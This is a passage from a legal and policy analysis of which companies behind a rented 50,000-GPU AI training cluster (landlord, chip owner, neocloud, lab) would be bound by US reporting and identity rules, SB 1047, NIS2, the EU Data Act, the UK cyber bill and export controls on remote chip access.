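The provider's core duty is to keep a written customer identification program. For each foreign customer, it would collect a name, an address, the source of payment, contact details and the internet addresses the customer logs in from. It would collect the same information for the customer's beneficial owners, meaning individuals who hold at least 25% of the customer or exercise "substantial control" over it. The provider would verify these identities before opening the account, keep the records for two years after the account closes or was last used, and certify the program to Commerce every year. Violations could bring civil or criminal penalties.

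Almost none of this applies to an American lab, because the rules exempt an account if the provider determines that the customer and all its beneficial owners are US persons. The provider must use reasonable diligence to determine this, but that takes little work for a neocloud that has just negotiated a multibillion-dollar contract. US persons include anyone located in the United States, so a foreign founder who lives in San Francisco would not make the lab a foreign account.

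The neocloud would still need a written program and would have to watch for changes such as a new foreign beneficial owner. A beneficial owner has to be an individual, so a foreign fund that bought 30% of the lab would not count, though a person behind the fund might. The Bureau asked for comments on what "substantial control" should mean, and that definition could matter more than the 25% ownership threshold for a lab with unusual governance.

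The other change is resale to foreigners. A foreign reseller is a foreign person who opens an account to supply the capacity to someone else. The American provider would have to ensure that the reseller ran its own identification program, give Commerce a copy of the program within ten days of a request, and end the relationship within 30 days if it knew that the reseller had not fixed a failing. A lab doesn't become a reseller by selling access to a chatbot, because users cannot install an operating system on it. Some labs now also give customers containers in which an AI agent can run arbitrary code, which is closer to the definition. An American lab whose service met the definition would itself be a provider and would have to identify its own customers.

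Suppose the sole customer were a French lab. The neocloud would have to verify the lab and its owners in full and report AI training to Commerce. A provider must report when it has "knowledge" of a transaction by, for or on behalf of a foreign person that "results or could result" in training a large model with possible uses in cyberattacks. Because "could" is enough, signing the lease would probably trigger the report, which is due within 15 days. The report would identify the customer and estimate the number of operations in the training run. These duties depend on the lab's nationality, whether or not it has exclusive use of the 50,000 GPUs.

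In one of the Bureau's worked examples, an American company agrees to train a model for a foreign company, using computing infrastructure housed in a third company's facility. The American company must report, but the Bureau gives the facility's owner no duty. The example doesn't establish whether the neocloud would have to report, because it includes no separate company between the facility's owner and the company doing the training. If an American lab trained a model for a foreign client on the neocloud's servers, the exemption for American accounts would seem to free the neocloud from reporting, even though the work was "for" a foreign person.

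CCIA's *IaaS Multi Association Letter* (2024), which several trade groups signed, objected that IaaS providers do not readily have access to information about their customers' AI training practices. It also asked how the rule would fit with the Stored Communications Act, which restricts what companies may disclose about customers without legal process. The objection about access is strong for bare metal. It is weaker when the sole customer is a well-known AI developer, because "knowledge" in the proposal includes awareness of a high probability. The Bureau would also infer knowledge from a provider's "willful avoidance of facts". A neocloud that had promised by contract not to look, as CoreWeave has promised OpenAI, might have had to explain why that promise was not avoidance.

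### Where the IaaS proposal stands

Digital Policy Alert's tracker entry, *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order*, has listed the proposal as "processing consultation" since comments closed in April 2024. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws and policies, also lists it as proposed and not enacted, based on a copy collected in March 2025.

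Commerce's proposed identity checks rest on Trump's own 2021 order, which he had no reason to revoke along with Biden's, so Commerce could still make them final. The training-run report and the duties for foreign resellers come from Biden's order and have lost that legal basis. BSA, a trade association for software companies, had asked Commerce to consider implementing the two orders separately because they had different contexts and goals. If Commerce finalizes only the identity checks, they will concern hacking and will largely not apply to an American lab's cluster.

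### "Acquire, develop, or possess": a report on the cluster itself

The reporting duty in Biden's order had no such exemption for American customers. Companies, individuals and other organizations that acquired, developed or possessed a large enough cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. The proposed rule, published in the Federal Register (2024), would have bound any US person and required notice by email each quarter, including plans for the next six months. The Bureau would then have sent questions, which the person would have had 30 days to answer.

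The order's "possess" became "coming into possession" in the proposed rule, changing a continuing state into an event. Three trade groups noticed the resulting ambiguity. CCIA's *Comments to BIS on Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models* (2024) called the duties unclear for a cluster that a company had already reported and was still running. SIIA (2024), which represents software and information companies, asked whether clusters in continuous use needed ongoing reports, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final* (2024) raised much the same question. The proposal provides for seven quarters of short "nothing new" notices after a report and none after that, so the government might hear nothing about a cluster for the last three years of a five-year lease.

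None of the three letters addressed whether a cluster's owner or its cloud customer should report it. The Chamber came closest, remarking that preparing reports would involve the teams that forecast "future customer compute needs", which suggests that its members expected cloud companies to do the reporting. The proposed rule defined "company", "covered U.S. person" and "training run", but did not define any of its three verbs.

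Law firms that summarized the proposal for clients filled the gap with different descriptions of whom it would bind. Locke Lord (2024) listed AI developers and "cloud computing providers". Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes Reporting Requirements* lists "developers and owners" of models and clusters, and Akin's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* lists "AI developers and hardware providers". A hyperscaler that owns its chips and rents them out fits all three descriptions. In the example cluster, the neocloud is the cloud provider, the special-purpose company is the owner, and either could be the "hardware provider".

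The special-purpose company has the clearest duty, since it bought the chips and so "acquired" the cluster. The neocloud's duty is nearly as clear, because it assembled the chips into a working cluster, which is the natural meaning of "developing" one. It also leases the chips and has physical custody of them, and under ordinary property law a lessee of equipment has possession while the lessor keeps title. The landlord has neither title to the machines nor a right to use them, and since it has leased out the hall, it would normally not possess what is inside.

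The lab is the hard case, but the better reading is probably that it has not come into possession of the cluster. The proposal defines a large-scale cluster as a cluster of computing hardware, and the lab has bought a service. It cannot move, sell or pledge the chips. However, it has exclusive use for five years and controls the software, and a court that cared about practical power might call this possession. The Bureau's stated aim also supports that view, because it wanted to find companies that "have the computing hardware necessary to develop" powerful models, and a lab with such a lease has the use of that hardware.

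This matters less because the same rule would have covered the lab separately. Any US person conducting a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, which would take the example cluster about a month, would have had to notify the Bureau.

The lab would have been much better placed than anyone else to answer the questions that followed a notice. They had to cover training activities, protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and results of "red-team" tests, in which people attack a model to find its flaws. A special-purpose company that notified the government of 50,000 GPUs would have been asked these questions about a model it had never seen. The list in the proposed rule has no specific entry for a cluster's location or computing power, although the order had required both and the Bureau could add questions.

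The Bureau does not seem to have had such companies in mind. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and described all of them as "well-resourced technology companies". It put the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours for each of 15 respondents. The proposal has no provision for joint filing, so the special-purpose company and the neocloud might each have reported the same chips. The government would then have had to work out that both reports were about one cluster.

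Chaudhry (2024), writing for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, recommended a chip registry to track large aggregations of hardware. A registry would help prevent double counting, since each chip would appear once, however many companies had a stake in it. It would need to record who uses the chips as well as who owns them, or the entry for the example cluster would name only a financing vehicle.

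### Do 50,000 GPUs pass the threshold?

The proposal counts machines as one cluster if networking of more than 300 gigabits a second connects them "transitively", meaning directly or through a chain of such links. The cluster must also have a theoretical maximum speed above 10²⁰ operations a second for AI training. For 50,000 GPUs to exceed that speed, each one must exceed 10²⁰ ÷ 50,000 = 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second.

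A GB200 can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision, a common number format for training. The cluster's total is 1.25 × 10²⁰, a quarter above the threshold, which about 40,000 chips would have reached. Networks for chips of this generation usually run at 400 gigabits a second or more, so the example cluster qualifies. It would not qualify if the test used realistic speed instead of the theoretical maximum, because its realistic speed is less than half the threshold.

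Whether the proposal covers the cluster depends on how computing speed is measured. The proposal counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, as chipmakers do. If it counted them as one, the cluster would come to 0.63 × 10²⁰ and fall outside the proposal. The proposal also excludes "sparsity", a technique for skipping zeros that lets chipmakers advertise twice the speed. But it does not specify the number format, and modern GPUs run about twice as fast at 8-bit precision, which developers increasingly use for parts of training.

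| 50,000 GPUs | 16-bit, operations per second | 8-bit, operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 0.49 × 10²⁰ (below the line) | 0.99 × 10²⁰ (just below) |
| GB200 | 1.25 × 10²⁰ (above) | 2.5 × 10²⁰ (above) |

CCIA and SIIA both asked for consistent methods of measuring compute, and the gap between the columns shows why this would matter for clusters too. A neocloud that wanted to avoid reporting could split the example cluster into two halves of 25,000 GPUs without a fast link between them. Each half would be at 0.63 × 10²⁰ on the 16-bit count and 1.25 × 10²⁰ on the 8-bit count, so the split would work only if the rule used the 16-bit count. It would also make the cluster much less useful for training one large model, so few labs would accept it just to spare their supplier from reporting.

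Splitting ownership of the chips has no technical drawback. Suppose two special-purpose companies each bought 25,000 GPUs, perhaps because two groups of lenders financed them. Neither would have acquired a cluster above the threshold if computing power is counted at 16-bit precision, but the neocloud would still have come into possession of the whole cluster. A duty on the company that runs the machines is therefore harder to avoid by rearranging the financing than a duty on their owners.

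### After the revocation

The executive order did lead to one round of reporting. On January 26, 2024, the Bureau sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop powerful models. It therefore had no obvious reason to survey a neocloud or chip owner with no model of its own.

Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. Another order, published in the Federal Register (2025), required three senior White House advisers to review every regulation and other action taken under Biden's order. A proposed rule has no legal force, so the neocloud and the chip owner do not have to follow this one, whether or not Commerce formally withdrew it.

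Besides Biden's order, the Bureau based its proposal on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from industry to assess its capacity to support national defense, and on an older order that delegates this power to Commerce. A later administration could revive the cluster report without a new statute, as long as Congress keeps the relevant parts of the Act in force.

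### "Operates": SB 1047

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 29. Most of the bill concerned developers, but one section addressed "a person that operates a computing cluster". That section used the same 10²⁰ threshold as the federal proposal and a lower minimum network speed of 100 gigabits a second, so the example cluster would also have qualified.

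The operator's duties began when a customer used enough computing power to train a "covered model", meaning a model that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. A run of 10²⁶ operations on the example cluster takes about 32 million GPU-hours, so it would meet the cost test at any price above roughly $3.10 per GPU-hour. The cluster could complete 68 such runs over the five-year lease.

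The operator would have had to record such a customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model. It would have had to keep these records for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request. It would also have had to be able to promptly shut down any resources the customer was using to train or run models. These duties would have applied regardless of the customer's nationality. Of the three texts, only this one would have required a neocloud to carry out substantial checks on a sole American customer.

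In the bill, "operates" seems to describe the neocloud, because the bill defined a cluster as a set of connected machines and its duties fit a company that supplies computing power to customers. The word could in principle describe the landlord, whose staff keep the building running, but it fits less well. The special-purpose company doesn't operate anything. The lab runs the scheduler on bare metal, so it operates the cluster in the everyday sense, but it has no customers for computing power, and the bill treated it as a developer.

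The neocloud could have complied with most of this easily, since it already knows the lab and can cut the servers' power remotely. The bill required only the ability to shut down, and a contract like CoreWeave's with OpenAI limits the use of that ability but doesn't remove it. The rule on repeated use fits a long lease badly. If a customer repeatedly used enough computing power for a covered model, the operator had to validate the information and repeat its assessment before each use. If one lab occupies the cluster around the clock, it is unclear whether "each use" would mean each training run, which the neocloud may be unable to see, or the whole five-year lease.

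Newsom vetoed the bill because it relied on the size and cost of models as a measure of their danger, not because of its cluster duties.

### The example cluster under all three

| Company | IaaS proposal: "offers" | Cluster report: "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession" | SB 1047: "operates" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord | No | Probably not | Probably not |
| Special-purpose company | Only if it is the lab's contractual supplier | Yes, as the buyer | No |
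| Neocloud | Yes, but with little to do for an American lab | Yes | Yes |
| Lab | No, unless it resells computing power | Doubtful for the cluster; yes for large training runs | No, though bound as a developer |

The neocloud is the only company that all three rules would cover, and the landlord is the only one that all three would probably miss. This holds only if the neocloud deals directly with the lab. If a hyperscaler rents the cluster and supplies it to the lab, the IaaS proposal would still require the hyperscaler to identify the lab, because an American reseller is itself a provider and must identify its own customers. Under SB 1047, however, the neocloud would operate the cluster but know only the hyperscaler. The hyperscaler would know the lab but might not count as operating the cluster, so the lab could use all of it without any company having a clear duty to check the lab.

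If the lab left after two years and another took its place, the terms "operates" and "offers" would require the neocloud to look at the new lab. But the cluster report might not show the change, because the chips would have the same owner, custodian and location.

### Laws and bills since 2025

Most of the measures that followed regulate developers. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, binds developers of frontier models and omits SB 1047's duties for cluster operators. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, also regulates large developers. In Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would make developers of advanced systems submit them to a federal testing program. The Remote Access Security Act would regulate rented computing power, but through export controls on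 foreign users.

Montana's 2025 "right to compute" law instead protects the ability to own or make use of computing resources. State restrictions on either must be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. The chip owner could therefore challenge a state rule as an owner, and the lab could challenge it as a user. A cluster operator that neither owns the chips nor uses them for its own computing would have to show that its role still counts as one or the other.

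Federal AI policy in 2026 has relied on voluntary measures. Under an executive order described by CyberScoop, AI companies may give the government access to frontier models for up to 30 days before release, and the program is not part of a licensing system. It applies to unreleased models, and a neocloud, which rents out computing power, has no model to submit.

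## Do European and British cloud laws cover a cluster reserved for one customer?

Read literally, European and British cloud laws might not cover the example cluster. They define cloud services by a pool of computing resources that is "shareable" or "shared", and the neocloud has promised all 50,000 GPUs to one lab. The definitions don't mention clusters with a single tenant. The American proposal on identity checks, by contrast, explicitly counted bare-metal servers rented to a single person as cloud infrastructure.

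The EU's cybersecurity law probably covers a cluster reserved for one customer. Whether the cluster counts as a cloud service matters less under that law than it seems to, because other categories carry much the same duties. It matters far more under the EU's Data Act, which gives cloud customers a right to leave early. In Britain, coverage depends more on the size of the data centre than on the number of customers using it.

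### NIS2: cloud services and data center services

The European Union's *NIS 2 Directive* (2022), or NIS2, requires companies in important sectors to protect their computer systems and report serious incidents. Because it is a directive, each member state passes its own law to put it into effect.

The neocloud fits most naturally under "cloud computing service", which NIS2 defines as a digital service that gives customers remote access to a "scalable and elastic pool of shareable computing resources" and lets them administer it on demand. The landlord fits most naturally under "data centre service", which covers the structures that house, connect and run IT equipment, along with their power distribution and environmental control.

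Providers in both categories must manage risks to their systems, including those from their direct suppliers, and their management must approve the measures. After a significant incident, they must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report a month later. Member states must set a maximum fine for the largest providers of at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

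NIS2 would require the neocloud to keep intruders out of its management network and to report a break-in, but not to find out what the lab was computing, including whether it had begun a training run.

### Can one tenant's cluster be "shareable"?

Recital 33 of NIS2 describes "shareable" resources as those "provided to multiple users who share a common access to the service", with separate processing for each user on the same equipment. The directive's binding text does not explain the term. EU courts use recitals, the introductory paragraphs of a law, to interpret unclear provisions but not to override clear ones.

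That is the best argument for leaving the example cluster out. One company has all the equipment for five years, and the neocloud would break its contract if it shared the equipment with anyone else. On bare metal, the neocloud doesn't divide up the machines either.

But the same recital lists private clouds among the types of cloud that the directive covers, and it takes the meaning of "private" from the international standard ISO/IEC 17788. Under that standard, a private cloud serves only one customer, and an outside company may own and run it. If exclusive use made resources unshareable, no private cloud would count as a cloud, and there would be no reason for the recital to list them.

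The two passages are compatible if "users" means people or teams rather than paying customers. The standard allows this reading, since one customer can have several separate tenancies on the same system for different groups of staff. A frontier lab has many researchers competing for the same GPUs, and its scheduler keeps their jobs separate. The fact that the machines are physical doesn't seem to matter either. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) notes that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, uses a definition that refers to "shareable physical or virtual resources".

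The case for coverage is therefore stronger. Coverage also fits the directive's purpose, because a break-in at a cluster holding an unreleased frontier model is no less serious when the cluster has only one tenant.

"Elastic" and "on demand" may be harder to satisfy than "shareable". Under Recital 33, an elastic pool grows and shrinks with the workload, and on-demand administration means the customer can obtain computing power without dealing with the provider's staff. The lab negotiated for its GPUs, pays for all of them whether or not they are busy, and can't add more through a control panel. But most private clouds also have a fixed size, and the lab may be able to start, wipe and reassign servers within the cluster through a control panel. A neocloud that supplied only the servers and their passwords, with no control panel, would have the strongest argument that it falls outside the definition.

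### Why winning that argument would gain the neocloud little

Recital 35 extends NIS2 to data center services that are not cloud services. A neocloud outside the cloud definition would still supply the lab with running machines in a powered and cooled hall, even though the landlord provides the power and cooling. A regulator could reasonably call that a data center service. If not, NIS2 also covers managed service providers, which install, run or maintain IT systems for other organizations.

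The main security and reporting duties are the same in all three categories, but some details differ. Under a 2024 EU regulation, a cloud provider must report a complete outage that lasts more than 30 minutes, while a data center provider must report a complete outage of any length. A neocloud that successfully argued it was not a cloud provider might therefore have to report more often.

Recital 35 also excludes in-house corporate data centers, which a company owns and operates for its own purposes. Nobody in the example can use this exclusion, because the landlord runs the building for a tenant and the lab owns neither the building nor the machines.

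### The example cluster in an EU state

Suppose the cluster is in Finland. The landlord provides a data center service because its staff run the power, cooling and physical security. That could change if the lease put the neocloud in charge of the transformers and chillers, as TeraWulf's leases to Fluidstack may do. The neocloud would then run the facility, and the landlord would be closer to an ordinary property owner.

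The special-purpose company probably has no duties, because leasing chips to an operator is neither a cloud service nor a data center service. NIS2 generally exempts small firms, but this company doesn't qualify as one, since the EU's size test considers turnover and assets as well as staff, and it owns about $4 billion of equipment. If the company were the lab's contractual supplier, it could count as the provider.

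The lab has no duty as a customer, but it may have one if it sells access to its models over the internet. Recital 33 counts software as a service as cloud computing, so such a lab may itself be a cloud provider. It would then have to manage the risks from its direct suppliers, which include the neocloud but not the landlord or the special-purpose company.

Whether the lab is a provider could matter a great deal after a theft. Suppose an attacker steals a researcher's password, logs in to the lab's servers and copies out a model. The neocloud may notice only some outgoing traffic, so it may not know there is an incident to report. The lab might discover the theft, but NIS2 might not require the lab to report it if the lab used the cluster only to train models for its own use.

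NIS2 gives jurisdiction over cloud and data center providers to the member state where the company has its main establishment, usually where it makes its cybersecurity decisions, regardless of where the cluster is located. If the neocloud had its headquarters in Amsterdam, as Nebius does, the Dutch authority would supervise it and the Finnish authority would supervise a Finnish landlord, so each would oversee only part of the same site.

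### The Data Act: a "shared pool" and a right to leave

The Data Act, an EU regulation that has applied since September 2025, has a chapter that makes it easier for customers to switch cloud providers. The chapter binds providers of a "data processing service", which gives customers on-demand network access to "a shared pool of configurable, scalable and elastic computing resources". Under the definition, customers must also be able to obtain and release these resources quickly, with little effort from the provider.

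If the example cluster qualifies, the neocloud's contract must let the lab move to another provider, or to its own equipment, on no more than two months' notice. The neocloud then normally has 30 days to help complete the move, or up to seven months if 30 days is not technically feasible. From January 12, 2027, it may not charge for the switch itself.

The neocloud has a better argument for exclusion under the Data Act than under NIS2. The Data Act's binding text uses the word "shared", which describes how the provider uses the resources, while NIS2 uses "shareable", which could mean only that the resources can be shared. The Data Act's recitals explain "shared pool" in almost the same words as NIS2, as multiple users served from the same equipment, but unlike NIS2 they do not list private clouds.

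The best reply comes from Article 31, which sets lighter rules for services built for one customer. They apply if the provider custom-built most of the main features for that customer's needs or developed all the components for that customer. The provider also must not offer the service at broad commercial scale through its catalog. Such rules would be odd if a service for a single customer could never be a data processing service. The inference isn't certain, because a provider can build custom software for one customer and run it on servers that many customers share. But Article 31 does make it hard to argue that a service escapes the Act just because it has one customer.

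It is unclear whether the example cluster would qualify for the lighter rules. The neocloud may have designed the layout, network and delivery schedule for this lab, and it is unlikely to list a 50,000-GPU cluster in its catalog. But the racks and chips are standard products, and the neocloud probably rents smaller numbers of the same servers to other customers. Counting "main features" does not clearly settle the question when the customer is mostly paying for scale.

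Even under the lighter rules, the lab could leave on two months' notice. Article 31 removes the ban on switching charges and the duty to help the customer achieve comparable results with its new provider, but it keeps the contract terms on switching.

This could be a serious problem for whoever financed the chips. Spread evenly over five years, the $4 billion of computing equipment costs about $67 million a month, so $2.4 billion would still be unrecovered if the lab left after two years. The recitals allow fixed-term contracts with "proportionate early termination penalties". A penalty equal to all the remaining rent might not be proportionate if the neocloud could rent the GPUs to someone else within weeks. It would look more reasonable if chip prices had collapsed and nobody wanted the GPUs. Lenders would have to estimate both the penalty a court would uphold and the chance that the lab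 could pay it.

CoreWeave can charge Meta for the rest of the contract term after a serious breach. But if the Data Act covered a neocloud's contract, the neocloud could not count on collecting that much from a lab that chose to leave.

On November 19, 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to both laws in its draft Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital rules. The main change to NIS2, shown in the marked-up copy in Osborne Clarke's *NIS 2 Directive* (2025), would let companies report incidents through a single EU entry point. The Data Act changes would exempt providers of customized services from most of the switching rules for contracts signed by September 12, 2025. But the exemption excludes infrastructure services such as bare metal, so it would not cover the example cluster, regardless of customization or contract date.

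The Data Act also uses a different location test from NIS2, applying to providers that serve customers in the EU, wherever those providers are established. If an American lab rented the Finnish cluster through its California company, the lab might not count as a customer in the EU, and the neocloud could avoid the switching rules even though every GPU was in Finland. If the lab rented it through an Irish subsidiary, the rules would probably apply.

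### The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act

On June 3, 2026, the European Commission published another proposal, the *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). It was still a proposal in mid-November, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service. Its main aims are to increase computing capacity in the EU and reduce dependence on foreign cloud companies.

The proposal takes its definitions of "cloud computing service" and "data centre service" from NIS2, so the dispute over "shareable" would carry over into it. It defines a "cloud computing service provider" as any legal entity that provides such a service, which in the example is the neocloud. Its definition of "data centre operator" comes from the EU's rules on energy reporting. Its list of definitions does not include "owner" or "user".

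The proposal defines "control" by reference to the European Defence Fund regulation, as the ability to exercise decisive influence over a legal entity. This means control of a company through shares or voting rights, not access to its servers. The distinction matters because the proposal is meant to address the risk that a foreign government could order a cloud company to hand over data or cut off service. Under this definition, an American parent company that owned the neocloud would count as controlling it, but an American lab that ran all the software on the cluster would not, unless it also had decisive influence over the neocloud.

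Most of the obligations on cloud companies apply only to those that join a voluntary scheme. A provider can apply for recognition at one of four "assurance levels", which measure how well its service resists foreign interference. The lowest level requires only a self-assessment, and the other three require an independent audit with a yearly review. Public bodies would have to buy services recognised at the lowest level or above. A neocloud that rents its whole cluster to a private lab does not need to apply.

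The neocloud might need to get involved if the lab sold its models to European governments as a cloud service. The lab would then be the provider seeking recognition, and auditors could hardly assess it without looking at the neocloud that runs its servers. The Commission expects some compliance costs to fall on cloud providers' subcontractors, which would include the neocloud.

The proposal offers data center operators mostly benefits. Member states would have to designate zones for new data centers, and an operator building in one would get help from a single office and a decision on its permits within 12 months. In the example, the landlord would probably get these benefits. The Commission would also monitor the "compute capacity available in the Union", but the proposal does not specify whether GPUs that one lab has reserved for five years count as available.

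### The UK: current law and the bill

Britain's current rules are the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, which also define a cloud service by its "shareable computing resources". Cloud providers above a certain size must take "appropriate and proportionate technical and organisational measures" to manage risks to their systems, as the law firm DAC Beachcroft explains. The regulations implemented NIS2's predecessor, a 2016 directive that explained "shareable" as NIS2 does but did not list private clouds. A neocloud would therefore have a somewhat better case for exclusion in Britain today than in the EU.

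The UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) would amend these regulations. Clause 4 covers data centers and clause 7 covers digital services. The bill is close to becoming law. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on November 24, 2026, and the Lords were due to consider the Commons' changes on December 7, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). MLex's *UK implementation plans for cyber bill include phased new duties* (2026) reported that the duties will start in phases after the bill passes and that the government plans to consult on technical thresholds.

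The biggest change for the example cluster is that the bill makes data centers an essential service. Travers Smith's *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* explains that the bill defines a data center by its physical facilities, including a structure for housing and running IT equipment and the electricity, cooling and security systems that support it. The bill covers sites with a rated IT load of at least 1 megawatt, or at least 10 megawatts for an "enterprise" data center, which an organization owns and operates only to support its own business.

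At Epoch AI's figure of 2.09 kilowatts per GB200, 1 megawatt powers only about 480 GPUs, and 10 megawatts about 4,800. The American cluster report would not have been required for a site with fewer than about 40,000.

Gowling WLG's *Regulating data centres* describes the lower threshold as applying to colocation sites, "hosting multiple clients". Even if the law required multiple clients, the example site would be covered with only one, because its load is ten times the 10-megawatt threshold for an enterprise data center. The number of clients could matter only for a site between 1 and 10 megawatts.

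The landlord would also keep its duties if the lab left, because the threshold depends on the site's rated load, which stays the same while the hall is empty.

The UK government's reasons for regulating data centers fit an AI cluster only loosely. One of its factsheets emphasizes that an outage would hurt many businesses, since 28% of British businesses and 62% of large ones rely on data center services. The example site has one direct customer, and if the lab uses it only for training, an outage might delay a model without interrupting anyone's business. In Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026), the minister, Kanishka Narayan, explains that capacity is a proxy for how essential a data center is. The regulator therefore doesn't have to show that anyone depends on a particular 100-megawatt cluster.

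Narayan added that the bill's rules on critical suppliers could cover smaller sites that supply essential services. Baroness Kidron's amendment, listed in the UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), would go further by letting the communications regulator, Ofcom, bring a data center of any size under the bill if an incident there could seriously affect the economy or daily life. Neither provision is needed to cover the example site.

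### The example cluster in the UK

If the bill passes, the landlord will have to manage security risks and report incidents. As under NIS2, it will have to send a first notification within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours. It will also have to identify and notify the customers an incident has probably harmed. Ofcom and the technology secretary will jointly regulate the landlord.

The neocloud's position is less certain. If it counts as a cloud provider, it answers to the Information Commissioner and has similar duties. If the cluster is not "shareable", the bill's new category of managed service providers might cover it instead. DAC Beachcroft describes these as organizations that provide ongoing IT and cybersecurity services, often with direct access to their customers' systems. A neocloud that monitors and repairs servers for the lab around the clock does something similar,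 although the lab doesn't own the servers.

The gap would matter if, for example, an attacker got into the landlord's cooling controls and forced a shutdown. The landlord would have to notify its customer, the neocloud, but the neocloud would be legally required to notify the lab only if it were also a regulated provider. Otherwise, the lab would have to rely on its contract to learn why its training run had stopped.

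As in the EU, the special-purpose company has no obvious duty, because it does not run a data center, supply a digital service or manage anyone's systems.

### If the lab owns the chips and rents only space

With colocation, most of the uncertainty about shared resources would disappear, because nobody would be supplying the lab with computing power.

| Definition | Company in the example cluster | Main duty | If the lab owns the chips and rents only space |
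|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 "cloud computing service" | Neocloud, probably | Manage security risks; report incidents | None for the cluster; the lab only if it sells a cloud service |
| NIS2 "data centre service" | Landlord; perhaps the neocloud if it is not a cloud provider | Manage security risks; report incidents | Landlord |
| Data Act "data processing service" | Neocloud, but open to dispute | Let the lab leave on two months' notice | None for the cluster |
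| Cloud and AI Development Act (proposed), "cloud computing service provider" | Neocloud, if NIS2's definition fits | None unless it seeks recognition | None for the cluster; the lab if it sells a cloud service |
| Cloud and AI Development Act (proposed), "data centre operator" | Landlord, probably | Mostly benefits, such as faster permits | Landlord, probably |
| UK cloud service (2018 regulations) | Neocloud, but open to dispute | Manage security risks; report incidents | None for the cluster; the lab only if it sells a cloud service |
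| UK data center (bill) | Landlord | Manage security risks; report incidents; notify customers | Landlord |

If the lab owned the machines, the landlord's duties would hardly change, since it would still run a building for someone else's equipment. The neocloud might no longer be involved. If the lab hired it to maintain the machines, the neocloud would fit the category of managed service provider much better than before, because the machines would belong to its customer.

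The lab would lose its right to leave under the Data Act, whose switching rules do not cover the rental of floor space and would not help with the lab's $4 billion of hardware. This may appeal to a neocloud's lenders, who could ask the lab to lease the GPUs directly from the special-purpose company and hire the neocloud under a separate maintenance contract. The same engineers would look after the same machines, but the neocloud could argue that it no longer supplied a data processing service. A court might disregard the split between the two contracts, particularly if the lab could not choose a different company to run the servers.

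If the lab bought the building, recital 35 would probably exclude the site from the EU rules as an in-house data center, whatever its size. In Britain, the site would be an enterprise data center with a load ten times the threshold, so the lab would take over the landlord's duties.

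## Who needs the export license when chips abroad are used remotely?

Until November 2026, the remote use of chips abroad usually required no export license. American export controls apply to goods, software and technology that leave the country or change hands abroad, and a customer who rents computing power over the internet receives none of these. A Chinese AI company that could not buy Nvidia's best GPUs could therefore rent them from a data center in Malaysia. A rule in force since November 19, 2026 closes much of this gap by requiring a license for the chips when their computing power goes to certain foreign customers. The rule is less clear about who must apply when one company owns the building, another owns the chips and a third runs the servers.

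### Why renting was not exporting

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports under the Export Administration Regulations, said in a January 2009 advisory opinion that those regulations do not cover providing computing capacity through a grid or cloud. It reaffirmed that position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The Bureau treated hosted software similarly, so a company could let foreigners run a program on its American server if they could not download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

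Under these opinions, Nvidia might need a license to send a GPU to a particular country or buyer. Once the GPU was lawfully in place, the company running it generally needed no license to sell computing time on it, even to a customer who could not have bought the GPU.

The difference mattered greatly to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, which already could not buy advanced AI chips freely, wherever they were based. Liu (2026) reported in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* that lawyers saw Washington's June 2026 guidance as more a clarification of that position than a new restriction. A Chinese group's Malaysian subsidiary therefore needed a license to buy a rack of GPUs, but not to rent one from a nearby neocloud. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) still described such rentals as legal in August, when a US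 agency was mapping them after the Chinese AI model Kimi K3 had drawn attention to the practice.

### What the new rule covers

The Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented. Commerce relied on a 2018 export control statute to skip the usual notice, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). The public can comment until January 19, 2027.

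The rule still regulates chips, but the license requirement depends on who will use them remotely. A company needs a license to export advanced chips, reexport them from one foreign country to another, or transfer them within a foreign country if it has "knowledge" that they will go into a data center that supplies a significant volume of computing power to certain customers. These are companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, and companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those places. The Bureau decides applications case by case.

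A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore is therefore a covered customer, but a lab that Chinese citizens founded there, with no Chinese parent company, apparently is not. A Chinese fund that owned 40% of a lab would probably not count as its ultimate parent. But the Bureau expects data centers and chip exporters to investigate "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in the listed places, so they would at least have to find out about the fund.

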